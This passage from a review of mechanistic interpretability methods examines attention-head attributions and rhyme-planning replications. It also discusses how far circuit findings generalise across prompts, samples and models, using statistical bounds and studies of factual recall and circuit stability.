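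The researchers also needed to know which heads carry each edge. In the March graphs, an edge can pass through any sequence of heads over many layers, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. Kamath and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders to describe the stream at every layer, so an edge between neighbouring layers passes through at most one head in sequence. This lost the exact linearity of the March method, because attributions now pass through the real feed-forward layers. They warn that the results may be harder to interpret or more specific to the prompt.

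They tested four cases by intervention, each on an individual prompt or a close variant of it.

| Prompt | What the heads respond to | Intervention and result |
|---|---|---|
| "… Aunt Sally. … Aunt" | Names in general, and names of aunts and uncles in particular | Removing the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys: the model predicts common aunts' names instead of "Sally" |
| "Le contraire de 'petit' est" (the opposite of "small" is) | Partly "opposite" features at the query | Inhibiting those features: the model begins to predict synonyms of "small" |
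| "In what year did World War II end?", with three options | "Correct answer" features on the right option | Weakening them on option B and adding them to A or C: the answer changes |
| "The color of a banana is yellow?" | Whether the colour fits the fruit | Replacing "yellow" with "red" features at the query: "Yes" becomes "No" |

In the French case, the March graph had shown "small" features leading to "large" features, and the researchers had suspected that particular attention heads reverse the meaning. The new attributions support this suspicion by tracing the change to a limited group of heads. In the multiple-choice case, the attributions support the suspected role of the "correct answer" features, but error nodes still hide much of how the model works out which answer is correct.

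In the banana case, Kamath and colleagues expected the model to first work out that bananas are yellow and then compare this with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it did. Instead, some heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and others when it doesn't. Scaling up the output of a single such head was enough to reverse the answer. The same heads seemed to distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", but for these sums the paper reports only attention patterns and attributions, with no intervention.

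Self-repair also seems to occur in Haiku. To stop the model from answering "Sally", the researchers had to alter roughly 3% to 10% of its heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they had to alter fewer than half as many. They suspect that, without freezing, later heads start attending to "Sally" when the altered heads stop, as in the Hydra effect, but they leave a closer study for future work.

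### Rhyme planning in other models

In one of the best-known cases from the March work, Haiku continues a poem. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," it writes "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active on the newline token before the second line. Suppressing both features and injecting one for "green" changed the final word only when they did it at the newline. They concluded that the model plans its rhyme before writing the line.

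They also injected "rabbit" and "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. This test was broader than the one for the Dallas case. However, one of the printed successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so they may not have required the exact word. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because the transcoder missed them or because the model doesn't always plan.

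Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same behaviour in the open Qwen-3 models. They found that larger models planned more successfully on other tasks, but that the models used little planning when completing couplets, even though the couplets often rhymed. Ameisen also led the work on the original method, so this check was not fully independent.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) used public transcoders to run an independent test on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Most of the prompts were poems that stopped just before the final rhyme. Jacopin suppressed the features for the natural rhyme and injected a different rhyme at each position in turn. Of the 444 combinations of prompt and injected rhyme, 247 showed a detectable effect, which was always strongest at the last token. Intervening at the newline had no effect.

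Random features also acted most strongly at the last token, where any added vector has the shortest route to the output, so the position of the effect is weak evidence by itself. The size of the effect was more informative. In two of the seven pairings of model, transcoder and rhyme, the injected word reached probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85, while no random feature raised its own favoured word above 0.003. In the other five pairings, the injected word stayed below 0.01.

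Jacopin then injected a word at the newline and let the models write the whole line. In 703 of 720 samples, the injected word became the *first* word of the line, and the rhyme was unaffected. The intervention was therefore strong enough to change the text, but it influenced only the next word.

These experiments could still have missed a plan. Jacopin searched for features whose output favours a rhyming word, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing back from a completed line. In the last experiment, Jacopin avoided this problem by not using features and instead copying the entire residual stream at the newline, at every layer, from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying. The experiment could detect an effect of about 1.4%.

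The small models therefore probably don't rely on a plan stored at the newline, though attention heads can still read the original rhyme word from the line above. Haiku is much larger and may work differently, so Jacopin describes the result as a boundary condition rather than a refutation. The finding about Haiku is hard for anyone outside Anthropic to check because neither the model nor its transcoder is public.

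## From a few prompts to a general claim

Lindsey and colleagues found rhyme planning in the model Haiku, but Jacopin could not find it in four much smaller models. A case study can also fail to generalise within a single model. Suppose a researcher studies the prompt "The capital of France is" and concludes from it that head A copies the capital of whichever country a prompt names. That claim goes beyond the original prompt in four ways, and each needs its own evidence.

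| What changes | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The wording | "France is governed from the city of" | The same countries in several phrasings, including some that played no part in finding head A |
| The item | "The capital of Kenya is" | A random sample of countries |
| The task | "The currency of France is" | Tasks where the description predicts a contribution, and tasks where it predicts none |
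| The model | The same prompt in another model | A search for heads that do the same job, since head numbers have no meaning outside one model |

If a claim holds when the prompt is varied in one way, that is little evidence that it holds when the prompt is varied in other ways. For example, Head A might work for every country in the world but stop working when the prompt no longer contains the word "capital".

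### What twenty successes rule out

Suppose the description of head A is wrong for a share $q$ of all countries. If we draw $n$ countries at random, it will hold for all of them with probability $(1-q)^n$. The highest failure rate that $n$ successes leave open, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Successes, with no failures | Failure rate could still be |
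|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A description that fails for about one country in seven has a 5% chance of passing 20 random tests in a row, and passing a single test rules out almost no failure rates.

The formula assumes that the researcher drew the prompts at random from a defined population and decided in advance what counts as a success. No number of hand-picked prompts supports such a bound, because the researcher may have picked the ones that work. The draws must also be independent. Phrasing a question about each of 20 countries in five ways gives 100 prompts, but $n$ is still 20 for a claim about countries. If the researcher drops the prompts that the model gets wrong, the bound applies only to prompts that the model gets right.

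### Factual recall on 106 prompts

Chughtai and colleagues extended the study of factual recall from single prompts to a dataset. They wrote 106 prompts by hand, covering ten relations such as "plays the sport of" and "has the capital city of", though their table of subjects accounts for only 93. They kept a prompt only if the correct answer's logit was among the model's ten highest, and they avoided facts with several acceptable answers. They studied Pythia-2.8B in detail and looked briefly at GPT2-XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models.

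They mainly used direct logit attribution, dividing each head's score between the subject and the relation. They also compared the right answer with two sets of wrong ones: other facts about the subject, and answers that would suit the same relation with a different subject. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", "Paris" is in the first set and "China" is in the second.

They found four mechanisms that add up to the answer:

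- Subject heads read from the subject and write facts about it, whether or not the prompt asks for them. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one still promotes "basketball".
- Relation heads read from the relation and promote many possible answers, such as a range of countries, without favouring the right one.
- Mixed heads do both.
- Feed-forward layers at the last position also promote many answers that suit the relation.

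Across the dataset, these supplied 18%, 24%, 27% and 30% of the answer's centred logit. Chughtai and colleagues excluded several components that suppress the answer from that calculation, so the percentages are not shares of the full logit.

They then cut each group's direct path to the output, which avoids self-repair, and measured the increase in loss (the negative log-probability of the answer).

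| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | Feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the capital city of | 67% | 206% | 91% | 223% |
| Is in the country of | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| Plays the sport of | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| Has the primary macronutrient of | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

All four groups matter for capitals, but relation heads hardly matter for nutrients and subject heads hardly matter for sports. The claim that models recall facts with four mechanisms therefore describes the dataset as a whole better than it describes every relation in it.

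This account supports part of Yu and colleagues' reading of the France prompt. In both accounts, one part of the network supplies facts about the country, another supplies a class of possible answers, and the model predicts "Paris" because it belongs to both. The dataset does not support a division in which attention supplies the country and feed-forward neurons supply the capital, because relation heads are attention heads too. The France study could easily have missed such heads because it used "London" as the foil.

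The dataset also bears on whether the feed-forward layers represent "capital". On "England has the capital city of", the five tokens that Pythia's feed-forward layers promote most are Budapest, Oslo, Birmingham, Belfast and Cincinnati, and London is not in the top 50. The top tokens for the most important relation head are "city" and "cities". These results fit "city" better than "capital", and Cincinnati counts somewhat against "famous city" as well.

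The sampling bound does not apply to the 106 prompts because they are not a random sample. They are also not independent, since the same landmarks appear in questions about cities, countries and continents. Still, they show that the account covers much more than one sentence about France.

### When the average describes no prompt

A head with an average contribution of 2 could add 2 on every prompt, or it could add 6 on half the prompts and subtract 2 on the others. In the second case, "the head supports the answer" is false on half the prompts. Self-repair is a real example of this problem, because it is so noisy from token to token that its average is a poor guide to any one prompt.

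The appendix of Chughtai and colleagues contains a more extreme example. For six heads, with three prompts each, they ranked the correct answer among all the tokens that the head promotes when it reads from the subject. The median rank is 4, but the average is 1,311, which on its own would suggest that these heads are nearly useless. One case accounts for most of the gap: for the Taj Mahal, head 26.8 ranks "India" at 22,630. Without that case, the average is 57.

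The same head works well for the Colosseum and the Eiffel Tower. On a wider set of 10,000 prompts, its strongest outputs are mostly words connected with Romance-speaking countries, the Netherlands and the Philippines. Someone who tested only those two landmarks would have concluded that the head names the country of any landmark.

Averaging can also merge two mechanisms into one explanation. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by mixing addition with an unrelated task, in which each prompt places several objects in labelled boxes and ends where the model must name what one box contains. They ran EAP-IG on each task separately and on an equal mixture, and kept the top 5% of connections. A faithfulness of 1 is a perfect match with the model.

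| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither task's circuit explains the other task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Fifteen percent of its connections came only from the addition circuit, and 55% came only from the box circuit. A researcher who didn't know the tasks were mixed would have had no reason to suspect two mechanisms. They might notice them by plotting the scores of individual prompts, or by grouping prompts according to which connections matter for them, as Rai and colleagues propose.

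### The same task in other words

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, the number of items or the kind of word, and found a circuit for each variant. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. For IOI, both worked in only 3 of 21 pairs. In the box task on Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

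These 86 pairs are not clear evidence of different mechanisms, because a circuit that works in only one direction may contain everything the other variant needs and more. Rai and colleagues rely more on the seven pairs where both directions failed. They resampled the test prompts to allow for noise, but they did not resample the prompts they used to find each circuit, so some of the failures may reflect an unlucky set of those prompts.

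How far a finding extends to reworded prompts also depends on what the researcher claims stays the same. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for every IOI prompt. For each head, they looked for the earlier outputs whose removal would stop the head from attending where it does. The circuits fell into clusters, which depended mainly on name order in GPT-2 and on smaller changes of wording in Pythia. When they translated the task, the models reused components across languages, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language. The same heads could therefore perform the task in French without performing it in the same way. Similarly, the circuit that Nainani and colleagues found for prompts with a second "Mary" kept the original heads but added ten connections.

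A description of a head can also hold across different wordings of one task but fail on another task. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that give examples of a task with prompts that give an instruction. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, head 16.25 promotes words related to "cities" for both versions of the country–capital task, but words related to "companies" when the task is to name the producer of a product. The description "this head writes 'city'" therefore fits only the first task. "This head writes the category of the answer" fits both, but it needs testing on further tasks.

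### How much a circuit depends on its sample

If a circuit describes the model and not just the prompts used to find it, a slightly different set of prompts should give nearly the same circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) checked this for EAP-IG on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement, and "greater-than", in which the model must complete a prompt with a year later than the one given.

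The researchers changed the prompts in three ways. In bootstrap resampling, they drew 100 new datasets from the original one with replacement, so each omitted some prompts and repeated others. They also generated fresh datasets and paraphrased the prompts. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of 100 connections each, with 72 in common, score 0.56.

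| Model and task | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, greater-than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | |
| GPT-2 Small, agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | |
| Average over all models and tasks | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if it reaches 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Of the eight combinations they report, only agreement in GPT-2 Small reaches 0.8.

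Oddly, resampling one dataset changed the circuits more than replacing it did. Méloux and colleagues take this to mean that individual connections vary with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust. But a fresh dataset contains sampling noise too, so noise alone should have changed the circuits about as much. The two experiments probably differed in some other way. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, circuits from bootstrap resamples gave a different answer from the model on 66% of prompts, and circuits from fresh datasets on only 15%. The average of 0.56 is therefore a doubtful measure of sampling noise alone.

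Some of the instability also comes from circuits that reproduce the model's behavior poorly. When Méloux and colleagues varied the method's settings on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the IOI circuits had between 3 and 12 connections, and their predictions differed from the model's on at least 69% of prompts. The differences among these circuits show that the procedure failed on this model, but not that the model lacks a stable mechanism.

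The results for GPT-2 Small are more informative. Méloux and colleagues patched every connection exactly, without the gradient shortcut, and found that a connection's effect often varied between prompts by about half its average. With the simpler method, EAP, the variation exceeded the average. An average over many prompts can still be accurate, since 100 independent prompts estimate the mean to within about 10% if the standard deviation equals the mean. Variation is more of a problem when the method turns scores into a list of connections, because a small error can add or remove a connection near the cutoff.

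Their greater-than experiment fits this explanation. Across 330 circuits found with different settings, only 464 of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 connections appeared, and only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. A claim about those seven is much safer than a claim about any complete circuit. A paper could report how often each connection survives resampling, which would require little more than running a fast method many times.

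### From one model to another

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it would mean for two models to have "the same" circuit. If we train a model twice from different random starting weights (seeds), nothing makes head 6 of a layer do the same job both times. Trott proposes five respects in which components of two models can correspond:

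- they perform the same function;
- they sit at a similar depth;
- they emerge at a similar point in training;
- they interact with other components in the same way;
- they occupy a similar region of the space of weights.

Researchers who claim that a mechanism generalises should say which of these they mean. Trott regards the first as the minimum and the others as additional evidence.

Trott tested the idea on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds of each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. These heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes. Their position was much less consistent, and in the smallest model they formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. The growth curves correlated at 0.99 between seeds and 0.95 between sizes, but any two curves that start low and level off will correlate strongly,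 so the shared time of emergence is better evidence. Trott deliberately chose a simple kind of head and closely related models, reasoning that if nothing generalised here, there would be little hope elsewhere.

A layer's relative depth, its position as a fraction of the network's total depth, may be a better guide than its layer number when comparing models of different sizes. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) trained linear maps from the layers of a shallow Qwen model to those of a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best.

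Trott identified his heads by where they attend, and he acknowledges that this doesn't establish what they do. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) shows why the difference matters. It used attention patterns to find the familiar classes of IOI heads in three models with roughly one billion parameters each, then removed them.

| Model | Heads that mattered most | Change in accuracy when removed |
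|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Previous-token heads | −82 points |
| OLMo | S-Inhibition heads | −32 points |
| OLMoE | Name Movers | −18 points |

Removing random heads from the same layers raised accuracy by 5 points in OLMo and lowered it by 0.6 points in OLMoE. Removing the previous-token heads from OLMo raised its accuracy by 6 points. A researcher who generalized from Pythia would have picked the wrong heads.

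The paper also concludes that heads with the Name Mover pattern in Pythia merely correlate with the task, because removing them raised accuracy by 7 points. This conclusion is less secure because *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* had found that removing the heads that find and copy the right name strengthens Pythia-1B's preference for that name, as later components overcompensate. So the heads may well supply the answer in the intact model.

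A description of what a type of head does can hold in one model but not in a larger model from the same family. In Pythia-2.8B, Chughtai and colleagues found that relation heads promote much the same answers whoever the subject is. In Pythia-6.9B, however, a head that attends only to the relation tokens promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers stopped the relation tokens from attending to the subject, the head no longer favoured the right sport. Earlier heads had apparently copied facts about the player into the relation tokens.

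### What a single case can prove

Trott considers the objection that interpretability might be idiographic, meaning that its goal is to describe individual cases. He grants that generalisation would then not be a concern, but argues that most researchers in the field want general laws. Another defence of case studies is that some general claims need only one case.

A single counterexample refutes a universal claim. The Taj Mahal example shows that head 26.8 does not output the country of every landmark. Similarly, the head in GELU-4L promotes "bottom" on any text, so a high contribution score does not always reflect the content of the prompt. It does not matter that the researchers were looking for failures, because a universal claim must hold for every prompt, including those chosen to refute it.

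One case can also prove that something exists. If swapping Texas for California makes Haiku answer "Sacramento", then at least one language model represents the state as an intermediate step toward the capital on at least one prompt. Establishing this doesn't require a random sample, but an existence claim based on one prompt needs stricter controls than an average over hundreds, because there are no other cases to offset a measurement error.

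It is easy to go beyond what either kind of proof supports. Someone whose universal claim has been refuted can weaken it to "usually", which one counterexample can't refute, and someone who has proved that a mechanism exists may go on to describe how models work in general. Either claim would need a random sample to support it. Chughtai and colleagues claim only to show that several mechanisms of factual recall exist, not that they have found all of them or measured how important each one is, so hand-written prompts are enough.
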